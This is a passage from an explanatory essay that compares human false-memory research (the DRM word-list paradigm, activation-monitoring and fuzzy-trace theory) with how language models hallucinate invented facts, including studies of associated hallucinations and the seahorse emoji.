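A model with the list in its context window has a copy of it. As the model processes the test word, it uses an operation called attention to compare that word's representation with those of all the earlier tokens. This works almost perfectly for a short list. de Langis and colleagues found that their models could repeat 50 digits with almost no errors, while people manage about seven. GPT-4.1 recognised words equally well wherever they stood in a list, whereas people remember the beginning and end best. A break for arithmetic makes no difference either, because the list is still in the context window afterwards.

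The simplest explanation for a model rejecting "sleep" is that the word matched nothing in the text. De Langis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, attributing the large models' success to more reliable encoding than in human short-term memory.

A model asked about the Delta Air train crash cannot check its weights for a missing name as it could check a list. A weak lure effect in the context window is therefore compatible with either a strong effect or none in parametric memory.

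Some models do show signs of a tendency to accept related items, as one might expect if they read their context imperfectly. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave models half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. When it was not, two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave a lower probability to "absent" for typical birds such as robins than for unusual ones. When the bird was on the list, typicality had no such effect. Roberts and colleagues suggest that doubt remains only when an item is not found, because it could have been overlooked. They add that the effect may be too weak to cause mistakes, and Cao and colleagues' version of Mistral made none on the lures.

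These exceptions support the argument, because the errors grow as exact reading gets harder. With 32 pairs and a fan of 1, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 99% of the time. With 980 pairs and the same fan, it accepted 17% of the recombined pairs. Its false alarm rate also rose from 13% to 65% during the test, as the context filled with earlier questions, many of them about recombined pairs.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tested recognition by meaning alone, using an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that a search engine can compare meanings. A word counted as "old" if its similarity score passed a threshold set high enough to reject every unrelated word. On the 24 lists from the 1995 study, 58.3% of the critical lures passed. The paper compares this with the human figure of 55%, but the closeness means little because the human figure is for free recall, and people accept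 more lures on recognition tests. Still, matching by meaning produced a large lure effect, while matching against the text had produced almost none.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would put the study phase into training. Researchers would train a model on related items, leave out the lure, and then ask about it with no relevant information in the context window. "Sleep" would not work as the lure because it already appears many times in every model's training data.

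Researchers could test whether related material causes false recall by inventing an island with fifteen towns. They would train a model on articles about the lantern festivals of fourteen towns, and on articles about the fifteenth, Oskel, that never mention a festival. They would then ask the model whether the Oskel Lantern Festival exists and, in separate conversations, when it began. For other copies of the model, they would leave out a different town's festival, so that the missing festival did not always have the same name. They would train further copies on different numbers of festivals. If related material causes false recall, the model should accept the Oskel festival more often after reading about fourteen others than after reading about two.

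Earlier work suggests that deleting the lure's exact name from the training text may not be enough. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model, found passages that it could complete word for word, removed them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them. Whenever Liu and colleagues searched the data for the source of such a passage, they found near-copies that had escaped the filter. Under their strictest filter, the share fell to about 1%, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model, which also completed a significant fraction of the removed passages.

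The training articles should also vary in wording. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained GPT-3 on short descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always answers in German. The training set contained 300 identical copies of each description, and GPT-3 went through it up to five times. It then acted on the descriptions at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Testing a model that has learned so little from its study phase wouldn't show much about false recall.

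Finally, the test needs invented names that have nothing to do with the island. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared how likely a model was to answer "real" rather than "fictional" for real things and for invented names it had never seen, such as "orrenite". A small Qwen model could tell the two apart, but training it on documents that presented a false fact as true damaged that ability. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that training a model on a false fact changed what it made up in response to unrelated prompts. Training on fiction may therefore make a model more accepting of invented names in general. Only a comparison with unrelated names would show whether the model accepts the Oskel festival specifically because it was trained on related names.

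### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 new sentences, showing each sentence one to three times. He counted a model as correct when its loss was lower for a studied sentence than for an unstudied one. After two exposures, accuracy was nearly perfect, even when the unstudied sentence was a paraphrase or differed by one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Weights can evidently hold a good deal of exact detail. However, in these harder tests the studied sentence was always the original and the unstudied one a machine-made variant, so the models may have favoured the original even before studying it. Orhan also didn't test whether studying a group of related sentences makes an unstudied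 one seem familiar.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), training led a model to produce a name that was absent from the training statements. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and other cities. None gave the city's real name, but the model could often identify it as Paris. When the researchers instead put up to 200 such statements in the context window and did not let the model reason step by step, it essentially failed. They had chosen tasks that would favour training, so the contrast may be unusually sharp. "Paris" was the right answer, so this was successful inference rather than false recall. Even so, the model's results with statements in the context window were a poor predictor of its results after training on the same kind of statements.

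Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closest to a fair test in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small models from scratch on descriptions of half of them. They then trained the models to answer questions about people in those descriptions and to say "I don't know" about others. Finally, they asked about 5,000 people who had never appeared in training, but whose first names, middle names and surnames came from the same pools.

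Wang and colleagues also varied how strongly a surname predicted a person's other attributes, from a weak link, where people who shared a surname had little else in common, to a strong one, where most of them might share a birth city. As the link strengthened, the models output "I don't know" less often when asked about people who were not in their training data. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant to this effect than models with 100 million. Because the researchers set the strength of the link themselves, this is good evidence that associations learned in training can cause a model to describe someone it was never trained on.

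The result is weaker evidence that the models treated the new person as familiar. If nearly everyone called Petrov in the training text came from one city, that city is a sensible guess for a new Petrov, even for a model that detects that the full name is new. The models also became less accurate about the people they had read about, so the strong link may have disrupted their learning more generally. Every question also asked for an attribute, which presumes that the person exists. Asking the same models whether they had come across this Petrov would help to separate false recognition from guessing.

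## Association: how related material brings an absent item to mind

Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer questions about unfamiliar people after learning to associate surnames with cities and other attributes. Psychologists have long attributed false recall in people to similar associations. In 1894 E. A. Kirkpatrick noticed that after he read out words such as "spool", "thimble" and "knife", many of his students also reported "thread", "needle" and "fork". He thought that the spoken words had made the students think of the others, which they then honestly reported as part of the list.

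### Activation and monitoring

The modern version of this idea is activation-monitoring theory, which Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) summarise in *How gist and association affect false memory*. The theory treats memory as a network with a node for each word. Hearing "bed" activates its node, and some of the activation spreads to connected nodes, with closer associates receiving more. By the end of the list, "sleep" has received activation from nearly every word. It then comes to mind easily during the test, and people may mistake that ease for a sign that they heard it.

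The second stage is monitoring. People try to weed out words for which they can't retrieve any details of the original experience, such as the sound of the speaker's voice. Both stages have to go wrong to produce a false recall:

P(false recall) = P(lure comes to mind) × P(monitoring lets it through).

If "sleep" came to mind for 80% of people and three-quarters of them accepted it, 60% would write it down. In a related account, associative-activation theory, children's false memories come from the same spread of activation.

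Activation seems to spread from one word to related words with little effort. According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review of word-list experiments, people still form false memories when something distracts them during the list or when they don't expect a memory test. Monitoring, which means checking whether a word was actually on the list, takes effort, and errors increase when it fails.

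In its simplest form, the activation that reaches the lure is

A = Σ aᵢsᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of the i-th word on the list and sᵢ is the strength of its association with the lure. This ignores activation that takes a longer route, for example from "bed" to "tired" and then to "sleep".

To measure sᵢ, psychologists give people a word and ask for the first word it brings to mind. About 64% of people given "bed" answer "sleep", so sᵢ for "bed" is 0.64. Psychologists call this backward associative strength because it runs from the list back to the lure. The experimenter built the list in the opposite direction, starting with "sleep" and looking up its associates.

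Suppose that every studied word has an activation of 1. For the fifteen-word "sleep" list, running from the strongest association ("nap") through "doze", "bed" and "awake" down to the weakest ("blanket" and "peace"), the sum is

A = 0.73 + 0.68 + 0.64 + 0.62 + 0.55 + 0.52 + 0.51 + 0.49 + 0.48 + 0.44 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.02 + 0 = 6.47.

In other words, someone who gave one association for each word on the list would be expected to say "sleep" six or seven times.

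### Why some lists work better than others

Deese found in 1959 that backward strength largely determined which lists produced false recall. He tested 36 lists of twelve words, and false recall of the absent word ranged from 0% for "butterfly" to 42% for "needle". The correlation between a list's average backward strength and its rate of false recall was 0.87.

In 2001 Roediger, Watson, McDermott and Gallo repeated the analysis with 55 lists of fifteen words and found a correlation of 0.73. The table shows five of their lists, with the backward strengths added up as above. People took the recognition test after trying to recall the lists.

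| Lure | Summed backward strength | False recall | False recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 6.47 | 61% | 80% |
| king | 3.45 | 10% | 27% |
| sweet | 2.58 | 54% | 78% |
| wish | 0.18 | 29% | 80% |
| bitter | 0.16 | 1% | 26% |

The words on the "sweet" list bring "sweet" to mind about sixteen times as often as the words on the "bitter" list bring "bitter" to mind, even though "sweet" and "bitter" are both tastes and the lists share several words. "King" and "wish" fit the theory much less well. The words on the "king" list strongly suggest "king", yet few people falsely recalled it.

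Roediger and his colleagues compared seven properties of the lists and lures in a regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. Together, the seven explained 68% of the variation in false recall. Because of measurement error, no analysis could have explained more than about 81%. Only two properties made a clear contribution of their own. False recall rose with backward strength and fell as people remembered more of the real words. The second result fits the monitoring half of the theory, since a lure with no accompanying details stands out more when people remember the real words in detail.

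Other experiments support adding the strengths up rather than averaging them. False recall rises steadily as experimenters put more associates of the lure on a list. Adding unrelated words to the list doesn't lower false recall, even though it reduces the average strength.

The direction of an association matters too. About 73% of people given "nap" answer "sleep", but hardly anyone given "sleep" answers "nap". This asymmetry helps rule out a simpler explanation, that people relax their criterion for any test word that seems to fit a list. If that were the cause, false recall should depend on how strongly the lure reminds people of the list (its forward strength). Forward strength had almost no correlation with false recall in the 2001 data. That evidence was limited because the experimenters built all the lists from associates of the lures, so the lists differed little in forward strength.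 But Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, deliberately varied forward strength while controlling backward strength, and false recognition did not change.

Association explains recall better than it explains recognition. Chang and colleagues tested 530 students' recognition of words from the same 55 lists, this time without asking them to recall the words first. Backward strength was still the best predictor of false recall in the older data, but the best predictor of false recognition was how closely related in meaning the words on a list seemed, as the rival fuzzy-trace theory would suggest. If models resemble people here, association should matter most when a model produces an invented name itself, and less when a user asks about one.

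### Associations learned from text

A language model could acquire many of the same associations, because words that people connect also tend to occur near each other in text. That would explain why the embedding model in *The Geometry of Forgetting* accepted so many lures. But vectors learned from text match human associations imperfectly. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect that "nap" makes people think of "sleep" much more often than "sleep" makes them think of "nap". A chatbot's next-token probabilities can differ depending on which word comes first.

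Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain hallucination by associations between pieces of the input and pieces of the output. They call these pieces subsequences. A subsequence is a set of tokens in their original order, but not necessarily next to each other. They define the association between an input subsequence s and an output subsequence o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)].

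This is zero if seeing s makes no difference to the chance of o, and positive if s makes o more likely. If the subsequences contribute independently, the log probability of an output is the sum of its associations with everything in the input, plus a constant for how common the output is:

log P(o | input) = Σ Ψ(o, s) + log P(o).

Suppose a model mentions Elton John in one reply out of a thousand. If "singer" makes him 20 times as likely and "Lion King" makes him ten times as likely, the probability rises to 20%. A phrase that halves his chances lowers it to 10%. As with the "sleep" list, many partial cues combine, and none has to be enough alone.

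Sun and colleagues asked OLMo-7B to complete a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would have been a correct answer, but the model produced singers who were not born there. "Successful singer" and "El" influenced the answer more than the birthplace did. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing: a common association outweighs a less common condition that the answer must also meet. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made the model more likely to produce Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. The association evidently worked even though the sentence denied a connection.

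The independence assumption is strong, because "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" all count as subsequences and are obviously not independent. Sun and colleagues present this part of their argument as an intuition rather than a proof. They looked for the cues behind a particular error by putting parts of the prompt into many randomly varied sentences and measuring how often the same error returned. They report that specific subsequences strongly influence the errors of both small and large models, and that the associations they found also appear in the training text.

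Their account distinguishes two kinds of error. In one, a false answer has much stronger associations than the true one. In the other, neither has strong associations, so small random differences can determine what the model writes. Questions about invented things pose another problem, because little in the training text is likely to connect the invented name with the right reply. The right reply to a question about the Delta Air train crash is that there was no such crash, but "train crash" has many associations with places, dates and numbers of dead.

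This also changes how the word-list experiment applies to a model. People learned that "bed" goes with "sleep" long before the experiment, and the list only activated the connection. A model learns the connections in training, and the words of the question activate them. On this theory, the question serves partly as the list and also as the test.

### Errors that resemble true recall

If the same associations produce both true and false answers, the two may be hard to tell apart inside a model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* on two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their 12,293 questions asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people listed in Wikidata. The two models gave similar results. The figures below are for Llama, which answered 3,506 of the questions correctly.

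Cheang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. They blocked attention from the name so that the model could not use it when answering, and measured how far this shifted the next-token probabilities. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They called an error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

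Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. A model that says he was born in Chicago may be making an associated error, because his name so often appears near that city's. A model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland may have nothing to go on except that Portland is a plausible city. Researchers can make associated errors too. The paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama "studied in the city of Chicago", but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

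The dividing line is rather high because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. Some of the "unassociated" errors therefore probably depended on the name as well.

According to earlier research that Cheang and colleagues build on, a model recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers add information about the person to the hidden states of the name. Attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token of the prompt. Later layers then extract the answer. Associated errors followed the same route. When the researchers interfered with any of these steps, associated errors and correct answers changed by similar amounts, while unassociated errors changed much less. The attention result was expected because they had used attention to sort the errors, but they got the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states of the name or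 of the last token.

The hidden states of the last token show why unassociated errors are different. By layer 25, the average similarity between the hidden states of different correct answers had fallen to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. It was about the same among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones. When a model has little information about the people in its prompts, its hidden states for them remain more alike because they mostly reflect the wording the prompts share, such as "The name of the father of".

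Associated errors were also more common for well-known people, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For people in roughly the lowest third of the popularity scale, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%, and the other 52% of answers were correct.

All this makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested three kinds of probe and two simpler signals (the probability of the answer and the popularity of the person). They scored each by how often it ranked a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones, on which the two simpler signals did no better than chance.

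Training the model to refuse also worked less well on associated errors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. Another copy, trained in the same way on associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

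The first copy also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. Learning to refuse questions about unfamiliar people therefore did not help it tell associated errors from correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, not whether the result is true. "Mainly" is fair, since the best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors and so must have picked up some difference. They tested only two small models, on four kinds of fact. Still, their finding resembles that for the Rice students, who often claimed to "remember" the lures. In both cases, an error built on strong associations was hard to tell from a true memory by the signs that usually accompany one.

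### Where invented things fit

Cheang and colleagues used only real people in their questions, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens with invented things. The outcome probably depends on whether the invented thing is the subject of the question or its answer.

When the invented item is the subject of the question, as in "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?", the model has no stored information about the name as a whole. The nearest case in the experiment is a question about an obscure person. When the model got these questions wrong, its errors were nearly always unassociated. Jung and Gonen found that models treat invented names much like rare real ones, which also suggests that errors about invented subjects would be unassociated. This would be good news, because unassociated errors are the kind that probes can detect and that models can learn to avoid by refusing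 to answer.

However, many invented names contain informative parts. A model asked where the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" is held will probably say Melbourne. Blocking attention from the name would remove that clue and change the answer completely. The test would therefore classify the error as associated, even though the model has no information about any such festival. The surnames Wang and colleagues used give similar clues. The test measures how much an answer depends on a name, but it can't distinguish an association with the whole name from associations with its parts. Researchers could separate the two by comparing invented names made from familiar parts with nonsense names that suggest nothing.

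When a model invents an answer, the question is often about something familiar. Someone might ask for a paper by a famous psychologist, and the model might make up a title that sounds like her work. The title would depend heavily on her name, which would make it an associated error and therefore hard to detect. The invented software packages that Spracklen and colleagues studied are probably often associated errors too, because models often repeated the same invented name from run to run, and Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors, like correct answers, concentrate the probability on a few possibilities. Not all invented references fit this description. GPT-4o made up more of them for disorders with small literatures, where it had fewer associations to draw on.

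### The seahorse emoji

Many people remember a seahorse emoji, usually with a curled tail and facing left. No phone keyboard has ever had one. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) calls this a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. The name comes from a common memory of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013, long after his release.

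In 2025, users discovered that chatbots made the same mistake. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that ChatGPT contradicted itself at length when asked whether a seahorse emoji existed. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, but they mentioned a blog post about the problem, so they may have looked up the answer rather than recalled it.

Some models added details. A hobby project called seahorse-bench collected answers from many models, and one answer described how the emoji looked on each platform. Apple's version was supposedly "slightly cartoonish", with a curved body and a long tail, and Google's was more realistic. The answer also gave a Unicode number, U+1F99B, which belongs to the hippopotamus. In another answer, GPT-OSS 20B kept proposing the dolphin emoji as a seahorse, even after noting that it was a dolphin.

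The best-known explanation is Theia Vogel's 2025 post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, which Spicker (2026) describes in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. Vogel used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. This gives a rough picture of the answer as it develops. In the late layers, she found something like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji".

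For an emoji that exists, this works well. The final step compares the hidden state h with a vector wₜ for each token t and gives the token a score of wₜ · h. If h is roughly the sum of a "seahorse" vector and an "emoji" vector, then

score(t) ≈ wₜ · v(seahorse) + wₜ · v(emoji).

A seahorse emoji would score highly on both parts, but no such token exists. In a made-up example, a fish emoji might score 0.6 for "seahorse" and 0.9 for "emoji", or 1.5 in total. The word "seahorse" might score 1.0 and 0.1, and a car emoji 0 and 0.9, so the fish emoji would have the highest total. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang giving the same explanation.

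Once the model outputs the fish, it becomes part of the context for the next token. The model can then detect that the fish is not a seahorse, and it often makes another attempt. There is still no seahorse token, so that attempt produces another wrong animal, which explains the long strings of sea creatures that users saw.

Spicker argues that this is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary is incomplete. A missing token explains why a model prints a fish, but not why it first answers "yes" or describes Apple's version of the emoji. Those claims are false, and a model that had learned that the emoji doesn't exist would have all the tokens it needed to say so.

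Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests two reasons why models say "yes". The training text may include claims from many people who believe in the emoji. A model that repeated those claims would be relying on a false source, as with bixonimania, which would not be false recall in the sense used here. Alternatively, people and models may independently make the same generalisation, since Unicode has so many sea animals that a seahorse seems bound to be among them. If so, the seahorse emoji is very like a critical lure, with the fish, dolphin and octopus as the studied list.

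Both may be true. One test would be to ask models about other sea animals that have no emoji and that few people misremember as having one. If models said those emoji existed about as often as they say the seahorse emoji does, generalisation would be the better explanation. Models trained since 2025 would be poor subjects for questions about the seahorse emoji, because their training text probably includes articles explaining that it doesn't exist.

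Those articles now need a correction. In July 2026 Emojipedia reported that the researcher Matt Sephton had found a small seahorse in the manual for a 1988 Toshiba word processor, the Rupo JW 95F. The manual calls its pictures "emoji". The seahorse appears in a set of zodiac animals in place of the dragon. The Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child", which may explain the substitution.

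heise online was therefore wrong to say that a seahorse emoji never existed. But the discovery probably doesn't explain why people remember one. Few of them can have used an obscure Japanese word processor from 1988, and Emojipedia hesitates to call it the source. The seahorse also never appeared in the early Japanese phone sets or in Unicode, which declined a proposal for one in 2018. A chatbot that describes how the emoji looks on an iPhone is still describing something that never existed.

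## Gist and exact detail: fuzzy-trace theory

The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which starts from meaning. Chang and colleagues found meaning to be the best predictor of false recognition. According to the theory, someone who hears "bed", "rest" and "dream" stores two kinds of record in parallel. Verbatim traces hold the exact words and how they sounded. Gist traces hold the words' meaning, especially the meaning they share, here something like "words about sleeping".

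Both traces help a person recognise "bed". They have opposite effects on "sleep", which fits the gist but matches no verbatim trace. Which trace a person retrieves depends partly on the question. In a 2019 summary of the theory, quoted in the terminology database Loterre, Brainerd and Reyna write that some cues favour verbatim retrieval and others favour gist.

According to the theory, verbatim traces also fade faster than gist traces, so false memories should outlast true ones. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran (2014), in *The Two Recollections*, give seven comparisons between an immediate test and a later one. On average, recognition of studied items fell from 71% to 55%, while false recognition of related items rose from 42% to 52%. They chose these comparisons as illustrations, so the averages may overstate the effect. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott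 Paradigm*, a 2021 review, describes a study of 6- and 11-year-olds in which false memory declined over two to three days.

False memories could outlast true ones even if gist and verbatim traces faded at the same rate. Losing either trace makes people less likely to recognise "bed", which they studied. Losing the gist also makes them less likely to falsely recognise "sleep", which they didn't study, but losing the verbatim traces makes that error more likely, so the two losses partly cancel out.

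### Rejecting a lure, or vividly remembering it

A verbatim trace can prevent an error through what the theory calls recollection rejection. *Recollection rejection* (Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of someone who studied "couch" and is later tested on "sofa". The test word may remind the person of having studied "couch", and they can then reason that "sofa" seems familiar only because "couch" was on the list.

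Changing the instructions gives evidence that people reject "sofa" because they remember "couch". Once they are told to accept related words too, that memory should become a reason to say yes. In the experiments that Brainerd, Gomes and Moran reviewed, this change raised acceptance of related words from 26% to 47% on average, after the reviewers corrected for a general shift in people's willingness to say yes.

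Recollection rejection is harder with the original word lists, because remembering "bed" does not show that "sleep" was absent. People have to remember most of the list before they can be confident that a word is missing. Results from the 55 standard lists fit this. People correctly rejected the lure 26% of the time for lists from which they typically recalled eight words or fewer, and 56% of the time for lists from which they typically recalled ten or more.

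A strong gist can also produce a false memory with convincing details, which the theory calls phantom recollection. In *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, Abadie and Rousselle (2023) explain that it typically occurs when many studied items share a meaning and the lure is an excellent cue for that meaning. The lure "sleep" meets both conditions, which may be why so many of the Rice students claimed to remember hearing the lures.

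The details in a false memory often come from real memories of other words. In some experiments, a man reads out medical words and a woman reads out furniture words. People who falsely recognise "doctor" often remember hearing it in the man's voice, and those who falsely recognise "chair" often remember the woman's. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran therefore distinguish remembering a word from remembering the details around it. Remembering "couch" helps a person reject "sofa", but remembering the voice that read out the furniture words makes "sofa" seem more like a word the person heard.

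### Measuring gist and verbatim memory

Nobody can observe a trace directly, and a yes on an ordinary recognition test could come from either a verbatim or a gist trace. Brainerd and his colleagues therefore developed the conjoint-recognition procedure. Three groups study the same list and take the same test, but one group accepts only studied words, another accepts only new words related to the list, and the third accepts both. The table shows how someone in each group should respond to a lure, depending on what it brings to mind.

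| What the lure brings to mind | Accept studied words only | Accept related new words only | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact memory of a studied word | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Phantom recollection of the lure | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Vague familiarity from the gist | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Let V be the probability that the lure brings back an exact memory, P the probability of phantom recollection, and G the probability of vague familiarity. The model assumes that these are independent, that P matters only when exact memory fails, and that G matters only when both fail. If nobody guesses, the three groups accept the lure with probabilities

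p(studied) = (1 − V)P + (1 − V)(1 − P)G

p(related) = V + (1 − V)(1 − P)G

p(both) = V + (1 − V)P + (1 − V)(1 − P)G.

The full equations add a guessing term, (1 − V)(1 − P)(1 − G)b, to each line. Researchers estimate b separately for each group from how often that group accepts unrelated words.

Suppose the groups accept a lure 49%, 51% and 79% of the time. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives V = 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30. Subtracting the second from the third gives (1 − V)P = 0.28, so P = 0.28/0.70 = 0.40. The first equation then gives G = 0.50. Phantom recollection accounts for 28 of the 49 percentage points of false recognition on the ordinary test, and vague familiarity for the other 21. If people had no exact memories to help them reject the lure, false recognition would have reached 70%.

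Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, reduced the procedure to a single group, who classify each test word as studied, related or unrelated. Someone with only the gist must guess whether the word was studied or merely related. If a is the probability of guessing "studied", and V is zero, the probability of falsely calling a lure "studied" is

P + (1 − P)Ga + (1 − P)(1 − G)ba.

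Abadie and Rousselle used this version with 34 adults and 38 children aged eight to ten. Everyone studied lists of eight related words, did a distracting task for a few seconds, and then took a test. For adults who did the harder distracting task, the estimates were P = 0.46, G = 0.93, a = 0.08 and b = 0.07. The formula gives 0.46 + 0.04 + 0.0002, or about 50% false recognition.

By Abadie and Rousselle's equations, phantom recollection accounts for about 92% of the adults' errors in this example. They write that it underlay half of the adults' false memories, but 0.46 is the probability that a lure produces phantom recollection, not its share of the errors. Among children with the easier task, the share is about 36%, although the estimate of P for children was too imprecise to rule out zero. Abadie and Rousselle also assumed that V was zero, so the experiment could not measure recollection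 rejection.

A good fit doesn't prove that people store two traces. Stahl and Klauer show mathematically that their basic model, without phantom recollection, fits any set of answers exactly as well as a model in which people remember an item and may or may not remember its source. They treat the equations as a measuring tool, not a complete theory of memory.

### False memories that increase with age

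Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that some false memories increase between early childhood and adulthood. This is surprising because psychologists had long found that memory became less prone to distortion over those years, and expert witnesses relied on this finding in cases involving children. Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci (2008), in *Developmental Reversals in False Memory*, reviewed evidence for the increase. According to the theory, as Brainerd, Forrest and colleagues (2006) set out in *Development of the False-Memory Illusion*, younger children connect the meanings of the words on a list less well, so they form a weaker gist and have less reason to accept the lure.

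The reversal is well established for materials of this kind. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* reports four experiments that found all six of the reversals predicted for word lists and 12 of the 14 predicted for videos. The effect varies in size. In Abadie and Rousselle's experiment, false recognition was 47% in adults and 42% in children, after subtracting errors on unrelated words.

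Associative theorists can explain the reversal too. Mark Howe, one of the developers of associative-activation theory, argued that children acquire more associations as they learn and come to activate them more automatically. A list about sleep then activates "sleep" more strongly in an adult than in a seven-year-old, and the explanation doesn't require a separate gist trace. Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding Developmental Reversals in False Memory*, defended their account of two opposing processes. Both theories predict the reversal, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

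Lists that separate meaning from association are a better test. "Piano" and "radio" are both associated with "music", but "piano" and "guitar" also belong to the same category. Abadie and Rousselle cite experiments in which lists with this extra similarity produced more false memories than lists without it, although both had the same backward associative strength. This result favours the gist explanation. However, *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* describes another comparison in which category lists produced as many false memories as associative lists of equal strength.

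Other evidence favours association. People process the word "stripes" faster after reading "lion", although lions have no stripes, apparently because "lion" activates "tiger". The experiment measured processing speed, not false memory, but it shows that activation can spread between words with little meaning in common.

Both theories also include a process that prevents errors, monitoring in one and recollection rejection in the other. The two processes are hard to tell apart when they get better or worse together, as they probably do after a delay. The review concludes that no current theory readily explains all the results.

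Fuzzy-trace theory explains some errors better than others. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, found it illuminating on false memories of related words but less useful on misinformation, where people adopt a false detail that someone suggested after the event. The suggestion can itself leave an exact memory, so retrieving exact memories does not necessarily prevent the error. A language model that repeats the fake studies of bixonimania poses the same problem for the theory.

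### Repetition and pictures

If exact memories prevent false ones, strengthening them should reduce false recognition. Studying a list several times usually has this effect. Hearing fifteen related words once is enough to establish the gist, so hearing them again probably strengthens memory of the individual words more than memory of the gist.

But repetition also strengthens the gist, and people benefit only if they can retrieve the exact words during the test. In a 2001 experiment by Aaron Benjamin, repeating the lists lowered young adults' false recognition when they answered at their own pace but raised it when they had to answer quickly. Kensinger and Schacter found in 1999 that repeated study and testing reduced false recognition in younger adults but not in older ones. Budson and colleagues (2000) found that false recognition increased over repeated trials in people with Alzheimer's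 disease.

Testing without further study can increase false memories. The Rice students accepted more lures from lists they had already tried to recall than from lists after which they had done arithmetic instead. Someone who writes down "sleep" on the first test has a real memory of writing it when they take the second.

In 1997 Israel and Schacter played word lists to people while showing them either drawings of the things named or the printed words. Those who saw drawings falsely recognised fewer lures. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999) attributed this to a distinctiveness heuristic, in which people who have seen drawings expect to remember one for every studied word, so they reject the lure "sleep" when they can't remember a drawing for it. Unlike recollection rejection, this doesn't require them to remember any particular studied word.

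A 2015 meta-analysis by Huff, Bodner and Fawcett found that distinctive study helped by making people less likely to connect the words with one another and by encouraging them to demand distinctive details during the test. It helped less when the same person studied some lists distinctively and read others normally. Failing to remember a drawing then means little, because the word could have come from a list without drawings. In these mixed experiments, people also made fewer errors on the lists they had only read, as one would expect if they had become stricter about every word.

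Brainerd, Gomes and Moran list several changes that make people more likely to say they "remember" the studied words, but only some of these reduce false memories. Presenting each word more often or shortening the list tends to reduce false memories, while paying full attention or thinking about what the words mean tends to increase them. Thinking about meaning probably strengthens the gist and the surrounding details more than the exact wording. They also list longer exposure to each word as a change that increases false memories, but a 2001 study by McDermott and Watson found that false recall first rose and then fell as exposure lengthened.

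### Exact text and general patterns in language models

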